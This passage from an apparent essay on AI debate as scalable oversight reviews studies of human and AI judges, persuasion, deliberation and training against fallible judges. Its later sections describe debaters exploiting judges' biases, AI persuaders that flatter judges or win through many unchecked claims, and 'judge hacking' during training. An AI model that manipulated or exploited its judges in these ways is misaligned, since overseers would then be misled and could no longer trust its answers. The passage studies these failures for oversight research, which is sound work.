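These judges had no opinion about the story before they began, so debate had to inform them but rarely had to change their minds. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied people who started with a belief, often a wrong one.

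Their questions covered ten scientific and technical subjects. For example, a participant first said whether anyone had built reliable supersonic aircraft. She then chose between two more specific statements. According to one, the United States held back an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. According to the other, it paid for exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. She chose again after reading a debate between two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5, one of which pointed out that Concorde was carrying passengers by 1976.

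Of the 92 people who judged a debate alone and answered the same question before and after it, 41.3% were right before and 57.6% after. Among 80 people in consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

When an assistance procedure changes a raw judgment, the change implies that the raw judgment was mistaken. With an answer key, we can check how often that implication is true. We calculated the counts below from the percentages that Carro and colleagues report.

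| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People who were wrong at first | 54 | 39 |
| Of these, changed to the right answer | 19 (35%) | 16 (41%) |
| People who were right at first | 38 | 41 |
| Of these, changed to the wrong answer | 4 (11%) | 18 (44%) |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |

Debate changed 23 judgments, 19 of which had been wrong. Consultancy changed 34, of which only 16 had been wrong, so people would have done about as well by changing their minds at random. The error model implied by debate is therefore much more accurate than the one implied by consultancy, but it is very incomplete, since 35 of the 54 people who began with a wrong answer kept it.

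Judges' confidence rose more after consultancy than after debate, even though consultancy did not improve their accuracy. A developer who compared the two procedures by judges' confidence would therefore wrongly choose consultancy.

Judges' accuracy was also low before the debate. Carro and colleagues wrote the false statements to be plausible, and about half the judges held a general belief that favoured the false statements. After the debate, 53 of the 92 judges were right, and random guessing would produce a result at least that good about 9% of the time. There is good evidence that debate moved people towards the truth, but only weak evidence that it made them reliable.

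Two other groups in the study read debates in the same way before discussing them with others. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group (127 people) and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other (105 people), but neither rise was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Across all three groups (324 people), accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, and this ten-point rise is probably a better estimate of the effect than the sixteen-point rise in the first group.

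Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit of debate carries over to related questions. After the debate, they asked another 89 people about a different point within the same subject. For example, someone who had read about the supersonic ban might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial or a test flight. Accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the original question beforehand, but it was not significantly above chance. Carro and colleagues infer that the benefit carries over because 58.4% is so close to the first group's 57.6%. However, the plausible range for the difference between the groups runs from about 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the data are consistent with both full transfer and no transfer.

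### Pooling the judges

The highest accuracy came from voting. After the experiment, Carro and colleagues sorted judges who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and weighted each vote by the judge's confidence. The groups were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it. With a simple majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. The judges had already taken part in other conditions, so this result is a reanalysis and still needs its own test.

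In groups where most members had started with the true general belief, the weighted vote after debate was right 86.1% of the time. Where most had started with the false one, it was right 44.4% of the time, up from 19.4% before the debate but still less than half. As the theory of juries predicts, voting did much less to correct errors that the members shared.

Discussion among the judges did not improve their accuracy. In the group of 127, judges talked in small chat rooms for up to ten minutes after reading the debate, and accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

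### When one side exploits the judge

In the same month, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) reached a much less encouraging conclusion in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They asked 369 people to judge one debate each about a detective story. One AI debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side argued in a style that targeted one of four known weaknesses in human judgment: the pull of first impressions, a tendency to overlook faulty logic, respect for technical language and a preference for longer answers. The truthful accuser used each style in half the cases, and the false accuser used it in the other half. Both debaters had to keep to the facts of the story.

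On average, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the side using such a style, whether or not that side was right. The plausible range is wide, from 2.9 to 14.2 points. If 50 in 100 judges would normally blame the butler, about 59 would blame him if his accuser used the style, and about 41 would if the debater accusing someone else used it.

Liu and colleagues' estimates for the four individual styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone. They had also screened the debates with six AI judges, keeping a manipulated debate only if it changed at least one AI judge's verdict in the intended direction and none in the other. The 8.6-point estimate therefore applies to arguments that had already swayed an AI judge, and a random sample of such arguments might have a smaller effect. For AI safety, though, the selected sample may be the relevant one, because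 training also selects arguments that win.

About 30% of those who read a manipulated debate correctly said which side was using the style. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the style may have protected them, or they may have been more careful readers. Judges who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. But nobody assigned them to think about that evidence, so they too may have been more careful readers.

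Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful accuser spoke first and 41% when the false accuser did. This looks like Ruth's trouble with cycle helmets. But the experiment used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the truth may just have been easier to see in the two where the truthful accuser spoke first. Running every story in both orders, as Kovařík and Carey proposed for debates in general, would separate the effect of speaking order from that of the story.

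The two studies of October 2026 measured different things, though they seem to disagree about whether debate works. Carro and colleagues compared people's beliefs before and after a debate. Liu and colleagues compared one style of debate with another and found that some verdicts depend on features of an argument that have nothing to do with who is guilty. They had neither a group that judged without a debate nor one that judged with a consultant, so their result can't show that debate leaves people worse off. Some verdicts could be swayed in this way even if debate corrects more mistakes than it causes.

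How much the weakness matters depends on what happens when both debaters exploit it. Two AIs trained to win would presumably learn the same tricks, which might cancel out. But it seems quite possible that jargon or bad logic helps a false case more than a true one, in which case they would not. Liu and colleagues gave the advantage to one side at a time and did not train their debaters, so their experiment does not show whether the tricks would cancel.

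### Believing an adviser who is usually right

In most consultancy experiments, the judge knows that the adviser may well be lying. People who use a good AI system, however, have reason to expect it to be right. Recchia and colleagues studied how this expectation affects their judgment.

In a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people who chatted with a language model answered hard questions better than people or the model did alone. A reanalysis casts doubt on whether they did this by questioning the model to find its errors. On a test of factual knowledge, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong, and they did best on the questions where they sent none.

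Recchia and colleagues suggest that a simpler strategy would explain much of the gain: you answer the question yourself if you know the answer, and otherwise accept the model's answer. Suppose a test has 100 questions with two options each. The model gets 70 right. You know 20 of the answers, including 10 that the model gets wrong. Alone, you would get those 20 right and guess about half of the other 80 correctly, for a total of about 60. With the model, you answer your 20 and accept its answers to the other 80, of which 60 are right. You score 80 without checking any arguments, which is more than you or the model would score alone.

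This gain comes entirely from knowledge that the person has and the model lacks, so it disappears once the model has all of that knowledge. The message counts don't prove that people used this strategy, since people may also talk longer about harder questions. But the pattern did not appear on questions about long stories, where prior knowledge would not have helped, which supports the idea that they did use it.

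Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people could talk to a model that was right 75% of the time by itself. With its help they were right 69% of the time, or 73% if they also read an argument for each answer. In the second, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

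The freelancers were right about 74% of the time, or 73% with the research questions. They would have scored 75% by accepting everything GPT-4 told them. Their research made some difference, because they moved less strongly towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong. But after 20 minutes of checking, they were still more confident in its wrong answers, on average, than before they started.

Their written explanations suggest why. Many took their failure to find a contradiction as confirmation, although a person with no legal training might search for 20 minutes and not recognise one. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias and caution that it might be weaker in a proper debate over several rounds, which they did not test. The research questions were also poor guides. Experts thought that only 39% of the questions for the answers GPT-4 got wrong would have pointed a layperson in a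 useful direction.

They also object to the usual baseline, a consultant that is wrong half the time. A judge who always believes it scores 50%, which is easy to beat. They recommend comparing with *open* consultancy instead, in which the model argues for its own answer. They knew of no published experiment in which any method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading model.

Average accuracy can be a misleading measure of oversight. Suppose an AI is right 95 times in 100, and a judge who watches a debate is right 88% of the time, whether the AI's answer is right or wrong. She would be right more often if she always believed the AI, but she would never catch an error. With debate, she would reject about four of the five wrong answers, along with about 11 of the 95 right ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed error does and how much effort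 it takes to recheck a right answer.

### Errors that assistance removes, leaves or feeds

Debate is good at removing errors that come from a missing fact, provided one of the debaters has the fact and can show that it is genuine. It also undoes some of the harm done by a one-sided account, which is where consultancy fails. Irving and Askell listed lack of knowledge and too little time to find things out among their reasons for correcting raw judgments, and the experiments support them on this point.

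Errors that come from a prior belief are harder to correct. Debate corrected about a third of the wrong answers in Carro and colleagues' three groups, and the vote mostly left shared beliefs in place. Some of these judges might have changed their minds in a longer debate or with a source they could check. Others may have been below the level of ability at which Irving and Askell guessed debate begins to help.

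A developer could try to avoid the remaining errors by discarding verdicts that the judge isn't sure of. In one version of Khan and colleagues' debates, dropping verdicts below 75% confidence kept 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%. For Carro and colleagues, the same cutoff gave only 74% accuracy. In Michael and colleagues' debates, even judges who were at least 95% sure were wrong 12% of the time. Filtering by confidence helps remove guesses, but it can miss systematic errors because judges may be confident in them.

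Some forms of assistance make human judgment worse. A consultant arguing for the wrong answer makes people more confident in it. Research can also make people more confident in a wrong answer if they already trust it when they start checking. A debater who exploits a judge's biases can win when it should lose on the merits.

### Which questions can have an answer key

Michael and colleagues chose questions that most readers got wrong when they had 45 seconds to look at the story, and that every reader with unlimited time got right. Khan and colleagues used a similar filter. This is a sensible way to find hard but fair questions, but it also selects for errors that people can correct with more time and information. If careful readers tended to make the same mistake about a story, the filter would have excluded that question. The answer key is therefore partly an assisted judgment, and the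 experiments show how well a short debate reproduces the answer people give after reading the whole story.

Even with this filter, the debaters thought that about one question in ten was fully ambiguous. The judge had to pick the answer that the question writer had marked correct, so on these questions she had to guess what the writer meant. Michael and colleagues point out that a person using a real debate system would have to resolve such ambiguities based on her own purposes and values, and that a debater might persuade her to accept a framing that works against her interests. Checking the debater's answer against an answer key would not detect this, because the answer could be correct under the framing she had accepted.

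Carro and colleagues needed subjects that people had some opinion on and that had a definite answer, but they found that these requirements conflict. The subjects people feel most strongly about, such as divisive political questions, often have no agreed answer. So they chose subjects that most people know and care little about. They wrote the statements themselves, from sources such as NASA, and no specialists checked them.

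In all these studies, the experimenter also chose the questions and told each debater which answer to defend, so the results measure how judges do on that selection. Irving's warning about error rates applies here too, since 88% accuracy on questions about science fiction is weak evidence of how accurate judges would be on the questions a trained debater would steer towards.

None of these experiments could have included Ruth's question about cycle helmets. Careful people disagree about it even after reading everything they want to read, so it would fail any filter that requires them to agree. An experimenter could mark "no" as the correct answer and count the judges who reached it, but that would only measure how many people came to agree with the experimenter.

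## Experiments on moral and political questions: does assisted reflection settle?

Without an answer key, an experimenter can't say whether Ruth's verdict on cycle helmets is right, but can still check whether it is stable. If her assisted judgment is what makes an answer correct, as the definitional reading holds, it should pass four tests:

1. **Order.** Ruth reaches the same verdict whichever argument she hears first.
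2. **Duration.** She gives the same verdict months later, provided she still remembers what she learned and has learned nothing new.
3. **Endorsement.** When she finds out how she came to change her mind, she stands by the change.
4. **Agreement.** She would reach the same verdict under any other reasonable procedure, so J(q, P) is the same for every P in the collection C.

If a verdict fails one of these tests, the definition gives two answers to one question. Suppose Ruth says no in March and yes in December, with the same facts in mind. Someone then has to decide which answer is mistaken, which the definition was supposed to settle. Failure also matters on the evidential reading, because a verdict that depends on who spoke first is poor evidence of anything else.

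A verdict can pass all four tests and still be wrong. A person who never listens to anyone will give the same answer whatever the order, keep it for life and happily endorse it. Hugh and his neighbours, who accept slavery, might also pass if nobody in their society could raise an objection they would take seriously.

### Order effects among philosophers

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) presented pairs of moral puzzles in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. Order affected the judgments of all three groups by a similar amount. This suggests that training, even that of professional philosophers, does not make moral judgments independent of order.

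Their follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested reflection under more favorable conditions. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each person judged two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone intervenes. In the switch case, the rescuer diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In the other case, the rescuer either pushes someone into its path or drops them there through a trapdoor. People rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral.

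People who saw the switch case first rated it 3.2 on average, on the good side of neutral, while those who saw it second rated it 4.2, slightly on the bad side. When the switch case came first, 24% rated switching and pushing as equally bad, compared with 45% when it came second.

Half of the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and to imagine other versions of the case. They had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering, and they took about twice as long as the others. Reflection changed their judgments, since 39% rated their two cases equally, compared with 54% of the others. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that it reduced the effect of the order of the cases. Philosophers, including those who claimed expertise on these puzzles or said they already had a settled opinion, were as susceptible to this effect as other academics. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise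 in Moral Judgments* reports that later studies have confirmed the finding.

Wording also had a large effect. In one puzzle, a disease threatened 800 people, and participants chose between a safe programme and a gamble with the same expected number of survivors. In this and a similar puzzle about a nuclear accident, 79% of philosophers took the gamble when the options described how many would die, and 32% did when the options described how many would be saved. One defence of these choices is that "200 people will be saved" may naturally mean *at least* 200, which would make the safe option better than it looks. If so, the wording should have had the same effect on the second puzzle each person saw, but choices there were closer to an even split.

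These results are evidence against the idea that people only need time to think. They are weaker evidence against debate, because thinking alone for about a minute and a half is a weak form of help, and a debater could tell the judge that she would have answered differently if the questions had come in a different order.

The design also isn't a full test of order, because people rated the first case before they saw the second. Those who rated the switch case first therefore knew less than those who rated it second. The questions about general principles come closer to a full test, because people answered them after seeing both cases. In 2012, philosophers' support for the doctrine of double effect, which treats harming someone as a means as worse than harming them as a side effect, was 62% after one order and 46% after the other. In the follow-up, it was 59% and 62%, a difference that could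 easily be chance. So it is still unclear how much order matters once people have heard everything.

### Ten months after a weekend of deliberation

In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced information and time for discussion, and then survey them again. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up to one of the largest such polls. In September 2019, 523 American voters spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing the economy, immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy. They read briefings checked by people with different political views, talked in small groups with a moderator, and questioned experts. A control group of 844 answered the same policy questions without attending.

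Republicans and Democrats started at opposite extremes on 26 proposals. By the end of the weekend, the parties' average positions had moved significantly closer on 20 of them, with some changes as large as 40 percentage points. The control group hardly changed. Ten months later, however, the participants had moved most of the way back, and the effect on their policy views compared with the control group seemed to have disappeared.

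Fishkin and colleagues don't think this undermines the exercise. They see a public consultation as a way to find out what people think when the arguments are fresh, and they expect memories to fade once people return to their usual friends and news. Their view is reasonable, but they treat the later opinions as the worse ones. A critic could say that the weekend distorted people's opinions, because they wanted to get along with the strangers in their group. Repeating the briefing after ten months would help separate these explanations. If forgetting caused the return to old opinions, many participants should change their minds again.

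Just before the 2020 election, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 points among the participants and by 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to greater political engagement among participants, who followed the campaign more closely and knew more about politics. The weekend therefore seems to have had a more lasting effect on voting intentions, which were not on the agenda, than on views about the policies discussed.

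### A change can last in either direction

Changes in moral views can last without good reasons behind them, which makes their duration less reassuring. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate the immorality of various acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then discussed some of the acts with them, arguing for a stricter view if a person's rating was below the middle of the nine-point scale and a more lenient one if it was above.

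| Direction of the chatbot's argument | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| More lenient (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |

Ratings of acts that people had not discussed in moral terms stayed about the same. Both kinds of change therefore lasted two weeks, although the chatbot chose its side based on the person's first rating, not the merits of the case. The sample was small, and extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people repeat them. Teng and colleagues say further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation, but choosing the chatbot's direction at random would have been more convincing.

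People may change their minds without hearing an argument. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants read advice for or against sacrificing one life to save five. As the title indicates, the advice influenced their judgments whether or not it came with a reason. On the 2018 account of debate, a raw judgment is a mistake if the best objections would make the judge drop it. If advice without a reason can also make a judge drop a judgment, a change of mind during a debate doesn't show that an objection caused it.

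### When people endorse a new mistake

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) shows that a change of mind reveals little by itself. In its experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped choose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes, yet the AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

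Among people who began by opposing the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. If we treated the judgment after the conversation as correct, nearly half of the opponents who talked to an AI would have been mistaken at the start. But the persuaders were arguing for assigned positions, and the debaters had voted for the positions they expected to argue most persuasively.

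The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they wrote. They made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against the AI. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

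People were also poor at noticing inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones.

Suppose two people drop their opposition to a policy, one after hearing ten true claims and the other after hearing ten false ones. Both feel better informed, and both would say they had corrected a mistake, so asking whether they endorse the change can't tell us which of them is right. Telling the second person that the claims were false might make her change back, so endorsement is better evidence when people know how they were persuaded. But this remedy requires knowing which claims are false. Ruth's adviser told her nothing false in either order, so there would be no false claim to reveal.

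Most of these changes would fail the duration test anyway. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their participants, and 2,782 from the attitude experiments rated the same positions again, a median of ten months after the conversation. The effect of the AI systems had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to detect. Some of the lost change may have been an improvement, since some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders.

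### What debate adds on contested questions

Hackenburg and colleagues' participants heard from only one side. In a debate, an opponent could point out false claims. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) tested debate with judges who included people with mainstream and sceptical beliefs about COVID-19. Each judge rated a claim as true or false, then either questioned two copies of the language model GPT-4o that argued for opposite answers over three rounds, or talked to a single GPT-4o consultant. Judges reached 70.1% accuracy with debate.

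The claims were controversial but factual, and they had an answer key. The study usefully adds to the experiments on factual questions, especially because its judges already held beliefs about the subject. It doesn't show what debate would do to a disagreement about values. Whether a government may require people to take a vaccine, for example, can't be checked against an answer key the way the vaccine's effect on deaths can.

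Carro and Mester, who ran the experiment about supersonic aircraft, had earlier tested debate on questions without an answer key. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) used 145 moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion, with four language models as debaters and a weaker model as judge. When the debaters took turns, the judge significantly favoured whichever spoke second, so its verdicts failed the order test. Having both sides argue at once, then swapping the order in which the judge reads them, avoids part of this problem.

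The models were also more persuasive when they argued for the answer they had consistently given before the debates than when they argued against it. This problem may be harder to design around. If it also occurs with human judges, the verdict on a moral question will depend partly on opinions the debaters acquired in training, and there is no answer key that would reveal this. When the models could choose a side, they tended to pick the one the judge seemed likely to prefer, based on a description of the judge. Irving and Askell worried that agents would confirm a judge's prejudices in this way if doing so helped them win.

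### Agreement with the help of a machine

Groups can also use AI to look for a shared position. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built an AI mediator called the Habermas machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and tested it with 5,734 people. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) describes the part of the study with a representative sample of the British public, in which groups of four or five people discussed the same nine questions, including whether Britain should make it easier for asylum seekers to enter.

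Rounds lasted about 15 minutes. Each participant wrote a short opinion, and the machine produced four statements meant to express the group's common ground. The participants ranked the statements and criticized the winner, and the machine wrote four revised versions for them to judge. One language model wrote the statements, and another predicted how strongly each participant would endorse them.

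Tessler and colleagues report that about 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. Participants also rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided afterwards, whereas people who only shared their opinions with one another remained as divided as before.

This is good evidence that the machine helps groups agree, but the agreement test is whether one person would reach the same verdict by different routes. Five people can agree after one procedure when they would have agreed on the opposite after another. The comparison with sharing opinions even suggests that the verdict can depend on the route, since two harmless procedures led groups to different results.

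The participants' approval is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the machine searches for statements they will approve of. A statement could win approval by being vague enough for both sides to accept. Vagueness can't be the whole explanation, since the participants' opinions also moved closer together. But neither the approval nor the convergence shows that the shared view was better than the views it replaced.

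The machine's rules also reflect a view about whose opinions should count. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that the first statements gave majority and minority opinions weight in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave minorities more than their share. Whether this corrects an error or introduces one depends on what a fair compromise is. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes two critics who make broader versions of this point. Volpe argues that aiming for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation as Habermas understood it. Palomo Hernández argues that choosing what to optimize, which data to train on and how to combine opinions already assumes a view of what deliberation should achieve.

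Later work tries to make deliberation take less effort. *Habermolt* (2026) observes that people still have to read, write and return as a discussion develops, and explores AI representatives that deliberate for them. A person's endorsement would then matter more, because if her representative changed position, she would not have heard the arguments herself.

### The experiment that would test agreement

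A limited search found no study that gave one person, or matched groups, different assistance procedures for a value question and then compared their verdicts. The closest is an experiment by Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*. In it, 1,173 Americans each considered one of three policies: work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), live facial recognition by the police, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasting. Participants then spent seven minutes answering a neutral chatbot's questions about their views, writing down their thoughts alone, or watching an irrelevant video, before discussing the policy by text in groups of three.

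The chatbot improved the discussion. The AI model that ran the chatbot also scored the discussions on a standard index of quality, and about 62% of the groups that had used the chatbot scored higher than the median group that had watched the video. The chatbot also made people change their minds sooner. Before the discussion, 30.1% of those who used it changed their rating, compared with 23.0% of those who wrote alone and 17.4% of those who watched the video. But by the end, the average change on a seven-point scale was almost the same in all three conditions (0.73, 0.76 and 0.79 points), and the direction of change did not differ either.

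This is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes that reasonable procedures agree. However, all the participants had the same kind of group discussion, and only the seven minutes before it differed. The averages can also be similar even if the two procedures would lead the same person to different views. If the chatbot would turn Ruth against a policy and her neighbour in favour of it, while the video would do the reverse, the averages would be identical.

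A little arithmetic shows how much a comparison of groups can reveal. Suppose experimenters assign people at random to two procedures, and let p₁ and p₂ be the shares who answer yes under each. Let D be the share of people who would give opposite answers under the two procedures. Then

|p₁ − p₂| ≤ D ≤ min(p₁ + p₂, 2 − p₁ − p₂).

If 95% say yes under both procedures, D is at most 10%, so the choice of procedure changes few people's answers. If 50% say yes under both, D could be anything from zero to 100%. Comparing groups therefore works well when nearly everyone agrees, but we can learn very little from it about questions like Ruth's.

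For those questions, the same people have to go through both procedures, although nobody comes to the second with a fresh mind. The Dallas results suggest a partial solution, which is to wait about ten months for most of the first effect to fade. An experiment might then go as follows:

1. People give their raw judgments on several value questions, such as whether to make cycle helmets compulsory.
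2. Experimenters assign each person at random to a debate with one order of arguments, a debate with the other order, or a set of answered subquestions. Everyone has access to the same facts.
3. Ten months later, half of the people repeat the same procedure, and the other half go through a different one.
4. Each person reads records of both sessions and says which verdict, if either, they stand by.

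The people who repeat a procedure provide the baseline, since some people will change their verdict whatever help they get. If 10% of them change their verdict, compared with 12% of those who switch procedures, the choice of procedure hardly matters for that question. If 40% of those who switch change their verdict, many of the verdicts depend on the procedure. The final step would show which verdicts people prefer to keep, but the experimenters would have to choose which record each person reads first, and that order could affect the result.

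## Training AI systems against a fallible judge

The experiments with human judges tested whether help made people's verdicts more accurate or more stable. But debate and amplification are methods for training AI systems, and training adds a difficulty those experiments mostly left out. A developer rewards the AI for answers the judge accepts, so if the judge wrongly accepts a certain kind of answer, even a rare kind, the AI learns to give it more often.

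An assistance procedure P implies a set of mistakes, M(P). That set only has to be roughly right for the questions and arguments the experimenter chose when P is used in an experiment, but during training it has to stay roughly right as the AI changes its answers to suit the judge.

### How a 1% error can grow

Suppose an AI can give many answers to a hard question, and a judge scores each answer from 0 to 10. Half of the possible answers are right, and she gives them 8. Another 49% are wrong, and she gives them 3. The last 1% are also wrong, but something about them appeals to her, and she gives them 10. If she accepts every answer she scores above 5, she is wrong about only 1% of the possible answers.

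Now let the AI draw n answers at random and keep the one she rates highest. It keeps a right answer if the draw contains at least one right answer and none that she overrates, so

P(right) = 0.99ⁿ − 0.49ⁿ.

| Answers drawn | Chance of keeping a right answer | Chance of keeping an overrated one | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 5.6 |
| 6 | 93% | 6% | 8.0 |
| 100 | 37% | 63% | 9.3 |
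| 500 | Under 1% | 99% | 10.0 |

Searching briefly for answers the judge scores highly improves the result a great deal, but a long search ruins it. The judge's scores rise throughout, so a developer without an answer key would think the system was still improving.

The damage occurs because the judge prefers the bad answers to the good ones. If she gave both a score of 8 and the AI broke ties at random, it would keep a bad answer at most 2% of the time, however long it searched, and her error rate would still be 1%. So, as Irving warned about debate, a developer can't tell from a low error rate whether a judge is safe to train against.

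Arcadia Alignment, a research group, ran a search of this kind with real models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 answers to each question, a weaker model judged them by giving each a score, and the researchers calculated the effect of keeping the highest-scoring answer out of up to 20. On programming problems, the judge's approval rose while accuracy fell. On a set of visual puzzles, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points. The main experiments used only 28 questions, but they suggest that whether a judge is safe to search against may depend on the subject.

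Training can optimize against a judge more strongly than a search through 20 answers can. In an experiment from *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), the judge accepted more than 99% of one class of complete but wrong answers between steps 101 and 150 of training. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, reports a related failure in models that learn from their own verdicts.

The styles of argument that swayed human judges in the experiment by Liu and colleagues are regular enough for debaters to learn through training, even if no debater intends to manipulate anyone.

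### An AI in place of the person

The judges in these searches were AI models. People can't supply enough verdicts for training, and a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of words. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, who study debate at Google DeepMind, expect the current generation of AI systems to judge the next. In their post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, people design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules, rather than evaluating the AI's answers directly. If they are right, choosing the assistance procedure would become most of what people contribute, rather than one contribution among several.

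Training against a predicted human judgment adds a layer to the error model. Let Ĵ(q, P) be an AI's prediction of the assisted judgment J(q, P). Training rewards answers that satisfy Ĵ, so an answer counts as correct if the AI predicts that a person would judge it correct. If Ĵ agrees with the person 97% of the time, and the person is right 95% of the time, then on a yes-or-no question Ĵ is right at least 92% of the time. But these figures hold only for answers similar to those the developer measured them on, and training changes the answers.

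In his 2018 objection, Christiano assumed the machine had a perfect table of what a person would do in any situation. A trained judge makes errors in predicting what a person would do, and the AI is rewarded for finding them. Iterated amplification has the same weakness, because each new model only approximates the assisted person it imitates.

These errors are possible even on the definitional reading, because a model of Ruth can easily be wrong about what she would say after a debate on cycle helmets. But the developer can check for them, even when the question is about values, by asking Ruth to judge a sample of the trained system's answers. The sample has to come from the trained system because its answers are the ones selected to score well with the model of Ruth. The developer must also decide beforehand which argument Ruth hears first, because otherwise the model has two verdicts to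 predict.

In most of the experiments described below, the judge is a weaker AI that gives its own verdict and isn't trained to predict anyone else's. This makes it a rough stand-in for a person overseeing a more capable AI.

### Does a critic improve the judge's verdicts?

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested AI judges on nine sets of questions, including reading comprehension, mathematics and logic. Judges did better after debate than after consultancy on every set. They also did better after debate than when answering alone if the debaters could see a text that the judges couldn't, as in the short-story experiments with people. On the other sets, debate helped only a little or not at all compared with answering alone.

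A further comparison is more relevant to training, where an AI usually chooses its own answer. When a lone consultant chose which answer to defend, judges accepted its answer equally often whether it was right or wrong. Rewarding the consultant based on those verdicts would reinforce wrong answers as strongly as right ones. When an opponent argued against the chosen answer, judges accepted right answers slightly less often but rejected wrong ones much more often. However, no consultant or debater was trained on these verdicts.

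Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic makes the reward more accurate. A strong model proposed an answer to a programming problem or an abstract puzzle and argued for it. In debate, a critic also said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged the answer. The score in the table gives equal weight to recognizing right answers and recognizing wrong ones.

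| Debater | Judge | Task | Change in score from consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points |

The last two changes could be due to chance, and the first shrank to 7.3 points with simpler instructions. In the three pairs where debate helped, judges accepted wrong answers less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected right answers about as often as before. Reducing wrong acceptances is more useful for training than reducing wrong rejections, because accepting a wrong answer teaches the AI to repeat it, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

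Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges checked less once there was a critic. More rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later account by Elasky and colleagues that adds a test on mathematics, describes the condition as a threshold of ability in the judge. Irving and Askell guessed in 2019 that debate might improve only judges above some threshold. The result gives their guess some support, but it comes from only five pairs, and the pairs that benefited were also the most capable overall.

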